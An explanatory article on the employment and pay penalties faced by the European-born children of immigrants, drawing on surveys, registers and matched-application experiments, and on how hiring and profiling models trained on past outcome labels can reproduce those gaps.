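# Employment disadvantage among the children of immigrants in Europe, and what hiring models learn from it

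## The second generation and the records that train hiring models

In much of Europe, native-born people with immigrant parents are less likely to have a job than people of the same age and education whose parents were also born in the country. Researchers usually call the children of immigrants the second generation and the comparison group the majority. The gap varies a lot by country and by the parents' origin, and in a few countries the second generation is more likely to have a job.

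Employers, public employment services and banks record whom they hired, who found work and who repaid a loan. Software developers train predictive models on these records, and other employers, services and banks use the models to rank applicants, sort jobseekers or price credit. If outcomes in the records differ between the second generation and the majority, the predictions can differ in the same way. How much of the difference the predictions reproduce depends partly on which outcome the developer chose to predict.

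### Who the second generation are

Their parents came in several waves. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, West Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland recruited workers for factories, mines and building sites, at first largely from Italy and Spain and later from Portugal, Yugoslavia, Turkey and Morocco. West Germany recruited in Turkey from 1961 to 1973. The German federal statistical office's release *65 Jahre Anwerbeabkommen mit der Türkei* (Destatis, 2026) puts the number of those Turkish guest workers still living in Germany at about 125,000. Around 2.6 million people in Germany now have a Turkish immigration history, and 1.2 million of them were born there.

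Migration continued after the oil crisis ended most of this recruitment. In France, according to *Immigrés et descendants d’immigrés en France* (2012), arrivals in search of work fell sharply after 1974, and family became the main legal ground for permanent migration. Other parents came from former colonies, moving from Algeria to France, from Suriname to the Netherlands, and from the Caribbean and South Asia to Britain. Refugees from the Yugoslav wars followed in the 1990s. Around the same time, Italy and Spain, which had sent many workers north, began to receive immigrants in large numbers. Insee, the French statistics office, finds that immigrants made up 6.5% of France's population in 1968 and 10.3% in 2021, and that newcomers were born in a growing number of countries.

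In France, the children of immigrant groups that arrived earlier tend to be older. INED's *Descendants of immigrants by age and country of origin* (2024), a table from the French institute for demographic studies, covers people born in France with at least one immigrant parent. In 2022, 59% of those with parents from Italy or Spain were 55 or older, and two-thirds of those with parents from Portugal were between 25 and 54. Of those with parents from African countries other than Algeria, Morocco or Tunisia, 53% were under 15 and fewer than 2% were 55 or older. Second-generation workers close to retirement therefore largely have parents from a different continent than second-generation school-leavers do.

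The size of the second generation depends on whether one immigrant parent is enough to be counted. In French statistics it is, and Insee's *Origines géographiques des descendants d’immigrés* (2023) counts 7.3 million people, 11.2% of those living in ordinary housing in 2021. But 57% of them have only one immigrant parent, so requiring two would leave about 3.1 million. German statistics now require two, as does the United Nations definition that Statistics Austria's *Foreign background* (2025) follows. According to *Vergleich der Konzepte „Einwanderungsgeschichte“ und „Migrationshintergrund“* (2025), from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), 5.0 million people in Germany had two immigrant parents in 2023, and another 4.0 million had one. Figures from different countries or studies may therefore describe different groups under the same name.

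The *9th Migration Observatory Report* (Frattini and Cugini, 2025) uses the European Labour Force Survey, a large household survey that national statistical offices run to common rules. Across Europe in 2023, 4% of people under 75 had two foreign-born parents and 5% had one. The EU had 449.3 million inhabitants at the start of 2024 (Eurostat, *EU population diversity by citizenship and country of birth*). If roughly nine in ten of them were under 75, about 16 million people had two foreign-born parents and about 20 million had one. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the survey's shares also cover a few countries outside the EU. The shares are highest in Luxembourg (10% with two foreign-born parents), Belgium, Germany and Switzerland (8% each), and no more than 1% in most of central and eastern Europe.

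Many in the second generation are too young to work. Frattini and Cugini find that their average age in the EU14 (the countries that joined the EU before 2004, excluding the United Kingdom) is 24, against 41 for the majority, and that 42% are under 15. In Germany, bpb reports an average age of 20.3, against 47.2 for people without an immigration history. The share under 15 is far higher where immigration is recent, at 73% in Italy and 70% in Spain, compared with about a third in Germany and France. Among people aged 15 to 34 in the EU, the OECD found that the share with at least one foreign-born parent rose by 2.3 percentage points in a decade.

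Young people everywhere have lower employment rates and shorter work histories, so a comparison that ignores age will make the second generation look worse off than it is. Age also means that ten years of hiring records from Italy or Spain can contain very few second-generation adults, regardless of how employers there viewed them. In Germany, the group is already a sizeable part of the working-age population. Destatis' *70 % der Eingewanderten sind erwerbstätig* (2026) counts 3.2 million people aged 15 to 64 with two immigrant parents and 2.5 million with one, out of 52.7 million people in that age range.

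### Gap, penalty and discrimination

The same Destatis release reports that 70% of working-age immigrants had a job in 2025, compared with 81% of people without an immigration history. An employment gap is the raw difference in employment rates between two groups, in this case eleven percentage points. For immigrants, the gap has many possible explanations, including foreign diplomas that employers do not recognise and a language learned late. Most of these explanations do not apply to people who grew up and went to school in the country, so researchers often study the second generation to learn how origin itself affects someone's chances.

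Some explanations remain, however, and education is the most obvious. Take two invented groups of 1,000 adults each.

| | Majority | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| With a vocational qualification or degree | 800 people, 85% employed | 600 people, 80% employed |
| Without one | 200 people, 60% employed | 400 people, 55% employed |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 80% employed | 1,000 people, 70% employed |

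The employment gap is ten points, partly because fewer people in the second generation hold a qualification. If they had the majority's employment rate at each level of education, 75% of them would be working (510 with a qualification and 240 without). Education therefore accounts for five points of the gap. The other five are the employment penalty, which is the gap that remains between people with the same education, age and other recorded traits. Real studies apply the same idea to several traits at once, usually with a regression.

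Frattini and Cugini find that the second generation in the EU14 face a penalty in getting a job, meaning a gap that remains after adjusting for age, gender and education. They are 5 percentage points less likely than the majority to be employed, and the adjustment does not change that gap. Among people in work, the second generation are 4 points less likely to hold a highly skilled job, but this gap disappears after the same adjustment.

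The second result does not by itself prove hiring discrimination, which means treating otherwise equal applicants differently because of their origin. Discrimination is one possible cause of a penalty, but there are others. Surveys record a person's level of education but usually not their grades or how much demand there is for what they studied. They may not record whether the person lives near growing firms, or whether their parents know anyone who could mention a vacancy. Some public jobs are open only to citizens. Any of these could make the children of immigrants less likely to be employed than people who look identical in the data, even if every employer treated every application alike.

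The absence of a penalty does not show that employers treat applicants equally, either. Suppose employers invite 20 of every 100 majority applicants to interview and 16 of every 100 equally good second-generation applicants. A second-generation jobseeker who sends 125 applications where a majority jobseeker sends 100 will get the same number of interviews, and a survey of employment might then show no penalty at all. Adjusting for qualifications can also conceal unequal treatment at school. If that treatment left someone with a lower qualification, comparing that person only with others at the same level removes its effect from the penalty. The penalty is best thought of as the gap that remains after adjustment, and its size depends on what the data include. Measuring how much of it comes from employers' decisions requires a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment on employers.

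### Training a model on past records

Most models that predict employment outcomes are supervised, meaning that developers fit them to past cases where the outcome is known. Each case has features, which are the recorded traits the model uses to make its prediction, such as education or months out of work. It also has a label, which is the outcome to predict, written as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.

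Public employment services, for example, use profiling models to predict how soon a jobseeker will find work. A very small one might have two features: whether the jobseeker has a vocational qualification (*q*, either 1 or 0) and how many months they have been out of work (*m*). The label is whether they found a job within six months. A logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common methods, combines the features into a score between 0 and 1:

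score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁q + w₂m))

The numbers *b*, *w₁* and *w₂* are the weights, which the training program sets. It starts from arbitrary values, computes a score for every past jobseeker, and compares each score with whether that person found work. The usual measure of error is −ln(score) for someone who found work and −ln(1 − score) for someone who did not, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the total error than a less confident one. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, computes the scores again, and repeats until the error stops falling.

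Suppose it ends with *b* = −0.2, *w₁* = 0.9 and *w₂* = −0.1. A jobseeker with a qualification who has been out of work for two months gets a score of 0.62, which the service can read as a 62% chance of finding a job in time. A jobseeker without a qualification who has been out of work for ten months gets 0.23. The developers check such scores against records they kept out of training.

A score affects people only when someone uses a threshold to act on it. The employment service might offer a training course to everyone below 0.35, or it might decide that people below 0.35 are too unlikely to benefit and spend the money on others. The person at 0.23 would be offered the course under the first rule but not the second, even though both use the same model and threshold. An employer who interviews the twenty highest-scoring applicants is also using a threshold, but one that changes with each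 pool of applicants.

Larger models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, but the loop of scoring, comparing and adjusting is much the same. Language models are a partial exception, because their developers first train them to predict text, and a recruiter can ask one to rank CVs even if nobody trained it on hiring records.

The procedure sets the weight on every feature without taking account of why outcomes happened. The weight on months out of work is negative because people with long spells out of work found jobs less often in the past, whether they had lost skills or employers had avoided them. Few datasets record where a person's parents were born, so a model rarely has second-generation status as a feature. Citizenship is a poor substitute, because Eurostat's *Foreign-born people and their descendants* (2023) found that 85.5% of EU residents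 aged 15 to 74 who were born in their country to two foreign-born parents were citizens of it. Other features, known as proxies, carry some information about origin. In the same Eurostat figures, 55% of this group lived in cities, against 37% of the majority, so even the type of place where someone lives separates the two groups a little. A home language or a particular district could separate them much more sharply.

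### What each label records

A hiring program learns what counts as a good prediction only from the labels in its training data. Developers mostly use an outcome the organisation already stores as the label, and the common outcomes differ in whose decision or behaviour they record.

- Shortlisted. This is a recruiter's decision, made from the application alone and often quickly. If the name or the school on a CV affected the recruiter, the effect is in the label. The applicants who were turned away never got the chance to show whether the recruiter was right.
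- Hired. Several people's decisions lie behind this one: the recruiter who made the shortlist, the manager who held the interview, and the applicant, who had to accept. Someone who declined the job can look the same in the data as someone the firm rejected, unless the firm also stores its offers.
- Rated well. This is a manager's opinion of an employee. Sales or output figures come closer to the employee's own work, although a manager may still have decided who got the good clients or shifts.
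- Stayed a year. Here the employee's choice to remain is mixed with the employer's choice to keep them. A resignation, a dismissal and a six-month contract that simply ran out all produce the same 0.
- Re-employed within a set period. Employment services use this label for profiling. It sums up the decisions of every employer the jobseeker applied to, along with how the jobseeker searched, what jobs the area had, and what help the service gave.
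- Repaid a loan. This is the borrower's behaviour, and no recruiter has a say in it. But repayment depends on income, and a borrower who loses a job and takes a long time to find another is more likely to miss payments.

Another complication is that ratings, retention and repayment are recorded only for people who were accepted in the first place. An employer has no performance rating for an applicant it rejected, and a bank cannot observe how a customer it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels.

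The six labels may not all be biased to the same degree, or even in the same direction, so evidence is needed to establish which of them carry the employment penalty and how strongly. Re-employment is itself an employment outcome, so a penalty in the labour market should appear in it fairly directly. The effect on performance ratings is harder to predict. If employers held second-generation applicants to a higher standard, the ones they hired might receive higher ratings than their majority colleagues, unless the managers who rated them were also biased.

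## Surveys and population registers: employment at equal qualifications

Most estimates of the employment penalty come from household surveys, in which people answer questions about their work, schooling and parents, or from population registers, which contain records that public authorities already hold. Neither source shows how employers choose between applicants, so researchers have to estimate the penalty statistically.

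### How a regression isolates the penalty

Take again the two invented groups of 1,000 adults, of whom 80% and 70% had a job. A linear regression describes everyone's chance of having a job with a single equation:

chance of a job = a + βQ + δS

Here *Q* is 1 for people with a qualification and 0 for others, and *S* is 1 for the second generation and 0 for the majority. In the example, *a* = 60%, *β* = 25 points and *δ* = −5 points. The penalty is *δ*, the difference between second-generation and majority people with the same *Q*. Real studies add a term for each further trait, so *δ* becomes the difference between people who match on all of them.

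A decomposition starts from the raw gap and splits it:

gap = β(Q_M − Q_S) + unexplained part

*Q_M* and *Q_S* are the shares of the majority and the second generation with a qualification, so education accounts for 25 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 5 of the ten points. The other five are unexplained. In the full version, called a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, researchers fit a separate equation to each group, so the unexplained part also includes any difference in how much a qualification raises each group's chances of employment.

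A straight-line equation can produce chances below zero or above 100%. To avoid this, many researchers use a logistic regression, like the small profiling model in the previous section, or its close relative the probit:

Pr(employed) = Φ(βX)

*X* stands for all the recorded traits, including origin, and Φ is a function from the normal distribution that turns any number into a probability. The weights in *β* are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually report average marginal effects. The average marginal effect of origin is the change in the predicted chance of a job when origin changes and everything else stays the same, averaged over the people in the sample.

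### The penalty in Belgium

Belgium has one of the largest employment gaps in Europe and unusually detailed data on it. In *A Broken Social Elevator*, Piton and Rycx (2021) linked the 2008 and 2014 rounds of the Labour Force Survey to the country's social security records. The survey recorded each person's education, and the social security records showed where the person's parents were born and whether the person had a job in each quarter from 2008 to 2014. Piton and Rycx kept people aged 30 to 64, most of whom had finished studying, which left 19,229 people and 538,412 quarterly observations. About 1,900 were second generation, which in this study means having at least one foreign-born parent.

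The probit model compares people of the same sex, age group, education level and region in the same quarter. Anyone without a job counts as not employed, whether or not they were looking for one.

Before any adjustment, 74.0% of the majority had a job, against 65.2% of the second generation with origins outside the EU, a gap of 8.8 points. After adjustment, the penalty is larger, at 12.9 points. Education explains almost none of the difference between the two figures, because 38% of this second-generation group had been through higher education, slightly more than the 37% in the majority.

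The reason is that the second generation was younger: 61% were under 40 and 6% were over 54, compared with 25% and 23% of the majority. Because the sample starts at 30, being young raises employment instead of lowering it. Belgians in their early sixties were 36 points less likely to have a job than those in their early thirties. Applying the study's age effects to the two age distributions suggests that youth alone should have put the second generation about 4 points ahead. Living in Brussels, where jobs were scarcer than in Flanders, offsets a little under 2 points of that lead. These estimates are rough because the parts of a probit do not add up exactly, but they show how a raw gap can understate a penalty.

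The 13-point average also combines groups with very different penalties. Piton and Rycx found a penalty of at most 4 points for people with one parent born in Belgium, who made up 72% of the second generation in their data. The penalty was 7 points for people with two parents from other EU countries and 21 points for those with two parents from outside the EU. Immigrants born outside the EU had a penalty of 19 points. The difference between 21 and 19 is well within the margin of error, so the children of two non-EU parents appear to have done no better than the immigrant generation.

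However, this compares the children of non-EU immigrants with all the non-EU immigrants in the sample rather than with their own parents, and the two groups have different mixes of origins. The change between generations varies by origin. The penalty hardly changes for the Maghreb (from 21 to 20 points), but it falls from 21 to 14 for countries that were candidates to join the EU, chiefly Turkey, and from 13 to 5 for African countries outside the Maghreb. These figures include people with one Belgian-born parent, who account for some of the improvement.

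Penalties for the Belgian second generation, in percentage points, from Piton and Rycx:

| Parents' origin | All | Men | Women | Without higher education | With higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Outside the EU | 13 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| – Maghreb | 20 | 17 | 22 | 23 | 13 |
| – EU candidate countries | 14 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| – Other African countries | 5* | 5* | 5* | 4* | 6* |

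*Not statistically different from zero at the usual 5% level.

Each column compares people with majority members in the same category, such as women with majority women, so the 22-point penalty for women of Maghreb origin comes on top of the lower employment of women in general. Higher education nearly halves the penalty for the non-EU group as a whole, but graduates of Maghreb origin are still 13 points less likely to have a job than majority graduates. Among men of Maghreb origin, the penalty shows no sign of falling between generations, at 15 points for immigrants and 17 for those born in Belgium. Among women of Maghreb origin, it falls from 29 to 22.

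Some of these estimates are based on small samples. The Maghreb row covers roughly 150 people, and its overall penalty could plausibly be anywhere between 15 and 24 points. Piton and Rycx had fewer than 35 people for several other origins and warn against interpreting those estimates at all.

De Cuyper and colleagues (2018) followed jobseekers registered with the Flemish public employment service from 2008 to 2012. Second-generation jobseekers of non-EU origin moved into work at lower rates than the majority, even at the same level of education. This outcome is very close to the label in a profiling model, so an employment service that trained a model on those years would have had this difference in its labels.

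### Where the penalty is large, small or absent

The second generation's employment gap is extreme in Belgium. Frattini and Cugini, using 2023 survey data, define the second generation as people with two foreign-born parents. Among people aged 25 to 64, this group's employment rate was 17 percentage points below the majority's in Belgium, 8 in France and 7 in the Netherlands, compared with an EU14 average of 5. In Belgium, the gap was even larger for the second generation than for immigrants. In Luxembourg, Portugal and Norway, the second generation's employment rate was higher than the majority's, by 9, 7 and 6 points.

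These country figures are raw gaps, and the Belgian example is a reason to be careful with the favourable ones. The second generation is younger than the majority even within the 25 to 64 range, so age may explain part of its lead in those three countries. In France and the Netherlands, the disadvantage grows when Frattini and Cugini compare people of the same age, gender and education, so the French penalty in 2023 was above 8 points.

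The size of the immigrant population does not seem to determine how far the second generation's employment rate falls below the majority's. Belgium and Sweden had nearly the same shares of immigrants and second-generation residents in 2014, according to the survey figures that Piton and Rycx cite. The second generation's employment rate was 59% in Belgium, 12 percentage points below the majority's, and 80% in Sweden, 4 points below.

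The most systematic attempt to compare countries began in the early 2000s. Sin Yi Cheung and Anthony Heath describe it in an article for the British Academy. Researchers in each country coded their national data in the same way and fitted the same statistical model, controlling for qualifications, age and marital status. Cheung and Heath call the disadvantage that remains after these controls an "ethnic penalty", which includes discrimination and any other source of disadvantage the controls don't cover. The results appeared in *Unequal chances* (Heath, Cheung and Smith, 2007).

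In most of the countries studied, the children of European immigrants competed on roughly equal terms with the majority, and sometimes did better. The children of immigrants from less developed countries outside Europe faced substantial penalties. In Britain, Sweden, Canada, Australia and the United States, they mostly had trouble finding a job at all, and those who found one did similar work to equally educated members of the majority. In Austria, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, they were less likely to find work and also ended up in lower-level jobs. Cheung and Heath suspected that this was linked to guest-worker recruitment, because many of the parents in these countries had arrived to do unskilled work.

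Midtbøen (2015), in *Ethnic Penalties in Western Labour Markets*, places France in the second group and Norway in the first. He suggests schooling as another reason for the split. Germany, Austria and Belgium sort pupils into separate tracks early, while Britain, Sweden and Norway do so later, which gives children of immigrants more time to catch up. He acknowledges that the data can test this only weakly, since there are few countries and each received different immigrant groups. A survey in 15 cities gives a slightly cleaner comparison because it covered people of the same origin in different countries. At equal education, the children of Turkish immigrants had considerable trouble finding work in Austrian, Belgian and Dutch cities, and much less in Swedish and French ones.

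A group can have low unemployment and still face a penalty at equal qualifications. Midtbøen reports that people of Chinese and Indian origin have remarkably low unemployment in the countries studied, but Cheung and Heath point out that such groups are often so well educated that their employment outcomes should be even better. A group can also have poor employment outcomes but face little or no penalty at equal qualifications. In Belgium, the penalty for people with parents from sub-Saharan Africa is too small to distinguish from zero.

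In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) finds that second-generation men and women of Pakistani, Bangladeshi and black Caribbean origin are all more likely than the white majority to be highly educated, but less likely to be employed. *Mind the gap*, a University of Essex briefing, also finds lower employment among the British second generation, and the gap is especially wide for university graduates. In Belgium, by contrast, the employment penalty for people of non-EU origin is smaller among graduates than among non-graduates.

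The Nordic countries have the best registers, and *Labour Market Integration of Migrants' Descendants in the Nordic Countries*, by Birgier, Guðmundsdóttir and Brynteson, reviews research based on them published since 2010. Most studies find higher unemployment in the second generation, but outcomes vary greatly with parents' origin. In Norway, people with Indian, Sri Lankan or Vietnamese parents have higher incomes than the majority in nearly every type of household, while those with Somali or Chilean parents have the lowest incomes in the second generation. Employment among Norwegians aged 25 to 39 with non-Western parents rose by 8 points for women and 4 points for men over a decade.

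Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues (2011), in *Ethnic identity and labour market outcomes of immigrants in Europe*, used the European Social Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Immigrants from outside the EU had an employment penalty of about 17%. Their native-born children's chance of being employed was, on average, not statistically different from the majority's, but those with a strong ethnic identity were less likely to have a job.

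This is good evidence against a uniform penalty across Europe, but weaker evidence that there is no penalty, because a sample too small to detect a moderate gap can also give a result that is not statistically different from zero. An average over countries can also hide large penalties in some of them when others have none. Kanitsar (2024) later pooled the same survey's rounds from 2004 to 2018 for 26 countries and found employment penalties in many of them, with important differences between countries. *The second generation in Western Europe* (Heath, Rothon and Kilpi, 2008) reviewed national studies from ten countries and concluded that minorities faced substantial employment penalties in all of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since the national studies mostly separate the origin groups that the European average combines.

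### Overqualification and pay

People with jobs can still be at a disadvantage if they are overqualified, meaning that their education exceeds what the job requires. Swedish studies covered by Birgier and colleagues find that overqualification is more common in the second generation than in the majority population, particularly among people with Iranian, Middle Eastern or North African parents and among those with degrees.

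Evidence from the rest of Europe is less consistent. The EU14 shortfall in highly skilled jobs described in the previous section disappears once Frattini and Cugini adjust for age, gender and education, as does the second generation's overrepresentation in elementary occupations such as cleaning. In a study of men in six countries, described in the Nordic review, Ballarino and Panichella (2015) found that second-generation men with the same education as the majority reached similar occupations in Germany, Sweden, Spain and Italy, but not in Britain or France. In Britain, IFS finds similar chances of professional or managerial work for the three groups named above, whereas *Mind the gap* reports a consistently lower share in highly skilled jobs for the second generation as a whole. The choice of groups and controls could explain that difference.

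Some of these averages also hide success in elite professions. In Norway, the children of labour migrants from Pakistan, Turkey, India and Morocco are overrepresented in medicine and law. Some whose grades were too low for a Norwegian medical school retook courses or studied abroad.

On pay, the largest study is by Hermansen and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025. They used records that link 13.5 million people to their employers in nine countries. IESE Insight's *Why immigrants earn 18% less than natives*, an account from the business school of one of the researchers, gives the main results. Immigrants earned 17.9% less than natives on average. For the native-born children of immigrants the gap was 5.7%, but this figure covers only six of the nine countries:

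| Country | Pay gap, immigrants | Pay gap, second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| Norway | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| Germany | 19.6% | 7.7% |
| Netherlands | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| Denmark | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Sweden | 7.0% | 5.3% |

Canada lowers the average; the simple average for the five European countries alone is 6.5%. Canada also accounts for much of the apparent progress between generations. Its gap shrinks by more than 25 points, compared with less than 2 in Sweden.

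About 80% of the second generation's pay gap came from working in lower-paid industries, occupations and firms. The gap within the same job at the same company was 1.1%. *Wage Disparities across Immigrant Generations*, a separate study of Norwegian registers, also finds that education and the jobs people end up in matter far more than unequal pay for the same work.

These figures cover only people who already have a job, so they cannot measure access to work. Applicants whom employers turned away do not appear in the pay data, which makes this another case of selective labels. Norway has the largest second-generation pay gap of the six countries, yet Frattini and Cugini find the second generation there more likely to be employed than the majority. A model trained on salaries or job grades would learn a different disadvantage from one trained on who found work.

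### What could explain the penalty

Parents' class is the strongest alternative to discrimination as an explanation for the employment gap. Many guest workers had little schooling and low wages, and the children of poor parents do worse in the labour market whatever their origin. Jensen and Manning (2022), in *Background matters, but not whether parents are immigrants*, tested this explanation for people born in Denmark. According to the Nordic review, descendants of immigrants had an unemployment rate about 12 percentage points above that of people with native-born Danish parents. When Jensen and Manning compared people whose parents had similar incomes, work histories, occupations and education, those with two immigrant parents were 2 percentage points less likely to be unemployed.

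One objection is that employers may have discriminated against the parents too, and comparing children from equally poor homes removes the effect of that discrimination. But Jensen and Manning's comparison still supports a narrower conclusion, that in Denmark a majority child from the same kind of home would apparently have fared no better.

It is unclear whether the Danish result holds elsewhere. Swedish research on the children of Turkish immigrants found that parents' background could explain their lower education but not their position in the labour market. A comparison of four Nordic countries found that young people with immigrant parents were more often out of both work and education, even after adjusting for background. Piton and Rycx had no data on parents' income or occupation, so they could not estimate how much of the 21-point Belgian penalty comes from class. Either way, the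 labels used to train a model on re-employment would contain the difference, and jobseekers' files do not usually record their parents' earnings.

In the Nordic countries, the evidence suggests that the second generation tends to choose subjects that employers want. Children of immigrants often study medicine, law and engineering, and in Norway they enter well-paid fields more often than the majority does, despite lower grades. Some researchers think they do this deliberately to offset the discrimination their families expect. If these choices offset some discrimination, a regression without field of study would understate the penalty in these countries.

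Grades are a more plausible explanation, since surveys rarely record them. Piton and Rycx cite a Dutch study of recent applied sciences graduates that did (Falcke and colleagues, 2020). Second-generation graduates with non-Western parents were still clearly less likely to get a job after adjusting for average grades or previous education. Skills that schools do not grade are another possibility. Hanes and Norlin (2011) used Swedish military tests of men born in 1973 and found that psychological traits and non-cognitive skills accounted for most of the difference in yearly earnings between majority and second-generation men. Their result concerns earnings rather than employment, and the parents of men born that early were probably better integrated than later arrivals. School and neighbourhood could also have shaped these traits before the men were tested in early adulthood.

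Piton and Rycx suggest that a single Belgian-born parent makes such a difference partly through networks, which help people hear about jobs that firms never advertise, and partly through that parent's knowledge of how the labour market works. Their data allow a partial check on the main alternative explanation, that employers react to surnames. Belgian children of that period took their father's name, so if surnames explained the whole penalty, people with a non-EU father and a Belgian mother should have had a penalty close to that of people with two non-EU parents. Their penalty was about 4 points, compared with 21 for people with two non-EU parents. The plausible range for the smaller figure runs from a penalty of 11 points to a small advantage. A foreign surname alone therefore does not account for the large penalty. This does not rule out discrimination by employers, because children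 of mixed couples may also have a more familiar first name, and mixed couples probably differ from others in class and in where they live.

Language should matter little for people who went to school in the country, but Midtbøen points out that employers can still use it as an excuse to exclude them. Most of these studies do not directly test the second generation's language skills, so small differences in writing or accent remain possible.

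Religion and identity are the hardest factors to interpret. In the working-paper version of their study, Bisin and colleagues found that among people of non-European origin, those strongly attached to religion were less likely to be employed. This could be because religious people look for different jobs, family roles keep more of the women at home, or employers avoid visibly Muslim applicants. The direction of causation is also uncertain for ethnic identity. Cheung and Heath classified people by country of origin partly because exclusion from work can itself strengthen ethnic identity. A survey that measures identity and employment at the same time cannot show which affects the other.

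The same ambiguity affects women's employment. Piton and Rycx note that more traditional gender roles could lower it, and so could employers who expect women of immigrant origin to be less committed because of their families. Rules against headscarves could keep some women out of particular jobs. Piton and Rycx's measure counts everyone without a job, including women who did not want one. Studies of unemployment leave those women out, which is one reason the two measures can rank groups differently.

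The district people live in can affect their employment if it is far from employers. In Belgium, 42% of the second generation with non-EU origins lived in Brussels, compared with 5% of the majority. Piton and Rycx adjust for region and still find the penalty, but they treat Brussels as a single region, and some of its districts are much poorer than others. Distance to jobs within the city could still explain part of the remaining penalty.

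Citizenship alone explains little of the employment gap. Frattini and Cugini find that the employment rate of second-generation residents is 3 percentage points higher among citizens than non-citizens, and 2 points higher after adjustment. In France, most children of North African immigrants are citizens, yet Midtbøen reports that their unemployment rate was three times the majority's.

Discrimination is the remaining possible explanation, and matched-application experiments have shown that it exists in many European countries. But these experiments measure replies to applications, so they do not show how much of a country's employment penalty comes from employers' decisions.

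### What a residual can prove

Statisticians call the part of an outcome that a model leaves unexplained a residual, and the penalty is a residual in this sense. Suppose a regression omits some trait *Z* that helps people find work. In a linear model, the penalty it reports is

reported penalty = δ + γd

where *δ* is the penalty with *Z* included, *γ* is how much *Z* raises the chance of a job, and *d* is how much more common *Z* is in the majority among people who match on everything else. (All three are positive here when they add to the disadvantage.) If a useful family contact raises someone's chance of a job by 20 points, and 30% of the majority have one against 15% of the second generation, the missing contacts add 3 points to the penalty.

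The formula also shows how large an effect an omitted trait would need to explain the penalty. In Piton and Rycx's data, higher education raises the chance of a job by about 20 points compared with lower secondary school or less. An unrecorded trait with the same effect could not account for the whole 21-point penalty even if everyone in the majority had it and nobody in the second generation did. Several weaker traits together might, or one very strong trait, such as not wanting a paid job. But not wanting a paid job is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the penalty for men of Maghreb origin is 17 points.

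Researchers can use a residual to rule out the explanations they measured. The Belgian penalty cannot come from differences in broad level of education, because the comparison is between people at the same level. Midtbøen's criticism is that the method measures the remaining gap but cannot divide it between networks, aspirations, hiring procedures and direct discrimination.

Discrimination can be larger than the residual. If *Z* is more common in the second generation, *d* is negative and the reported penalty is too small. Ambition or a well-chosen degree could have this effect. In the Danish comparison, the second generation did slightly better than majority children from similar homes, but a field experiment in Denmark found that employers discriminated against minority applicants. Both findings can be right if minority applicants make up for rejections by applying more widely or preparing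 better.

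## Field experiments: matched applications from people born in the country

Researchers can observe employers' decisions directly by running a matched-application experiment. They write the applications and send them to real employers, so they know that the applicants are equally qualified. The most useful experiments for studying the second generation are those in which the minority applicant went to school in the country and writes its language fluently, because employers then have little reason to doubt the applicant's diploma or language skills.

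### How the experiments work

Midtbøen (2016), in *Discrimination of the Second Generation*, describes a typical experiment, which ran in the Oslo area from November 2009 to November 2010.

1. The researchers wrote pairs of CVs and cover letters for 12 occupations. The two applicants in a pair had equivalent education, experience and skills, all acquired in Norway. Experienced recruiters checked that the applications were realistic and equally good.
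2. One applicant in each pair got a Norwegian name (Andreas Hansen or Ida Johansen) and the other a Pakistani name (Kamran Ahmad or Saera Rashid). All were 25, so a Pakistani name above a Norwegian education suggested a child of immigrants.
3. The researchers assigned the names to the documents at random. If one CV was slightly better than the other, the advantage would go to each name about equally often.
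4. They sent both applications to the same advertised vacancy and checked the applicants' email and voicemail every day. If an employer only asked for a call back, they wrote to find out whether this meant an interview. They then politely declined.

They did this for 900 vacancies, with the following results:

| Whom the employer invited | Vacancies |
|---|---|
| Neither applicant | 497 |
| Both | 269 |
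| Only the applicant with a Norwegian name | 116 |
| Only the applicant with a Pakistani name | 18 |

The callback rate, the share of applications that led to an invitation, was (269 + 116) / 900 = 42.8% for Norwegian names and (269 + 18) / 900 = 31.9% for Pakistani names. The ratio of the two rates is 1.34, so an applicant with a Pakistani name had to send 134 applications to get as many invitations as an applicant with a Norwegian name got from 100. Pakistani names received 25% fewer invitations than Norwegian names. The study's published abstract mistakenly gives this 25% as the advantage of a Norwegian name, which is 34%.

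An employer who invites only one of two equally good applicants may have picked that one by chance, so one pair proves nothing about that employer. But if names made no difference, the 134 employers who invited only one applicant should, taken together, have split about evenly between the two names. They split 116 to 18, which would practically never happen by chance.

Some newer experiments send only one application to each vacancy and compare reply rates across vacancies. This requires more vacancies, but it lets researchers vary many traits at once without making employers suspicious.

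### Norway and Sweden

The Norwegian results varied greatly between jobs. For driving and warehouse jobs, applicants with Pakistani names received less than half as many invitations as their counterparts, while for nursing and pre-school teaching the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the private sector, applicants with Pakistani names received 36% fewer invitations, while in the public sector there was no clear difference. Midtbøen suggests that formal recruitment procedures in the public sector may limit the effect of managers' stereotypes.

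Overall, a Pakistani name reduced invitations by 41% for men and 17% for women. The reduction was larger for men because the researchers had sent most of the men's applications to male-dominated private firms and most of the women's to female-dominated public employers. In the six occupations where both sexes applied, a Pakistani name reduced invitations from private firms by 52% for women and 40% for men.

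In a second Norwegian experiment, Gunn Elisabeth Birkelund and her group sent nearly 1,800 applications to around 900 vacancies in four cities between 2011 and 2013 (University of Oslo, 2016). Employers again preferred applicants with Norwegian names, although demand for labour was high at the time.

*Is It Your Foreign Name or Foreign Qualifications?* (Carlsson and Rooth, 2008) tested the first and second generations side by side in Sweden, with three applications sent to each of 1,314 vacancies in Stockholm and Gothenburg. All three applicants were men in their twenties with two to four years of Swedish work experience. One had a Swedish name, and one had a Middle Eastern name but had been born and educated in Sweden. The third had a Middle Eastern name and had immigrated after finishing his education abroad. His application mentioned a Swedish language course and, where relevant, official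 Swedish approval of his foreign qualifications.

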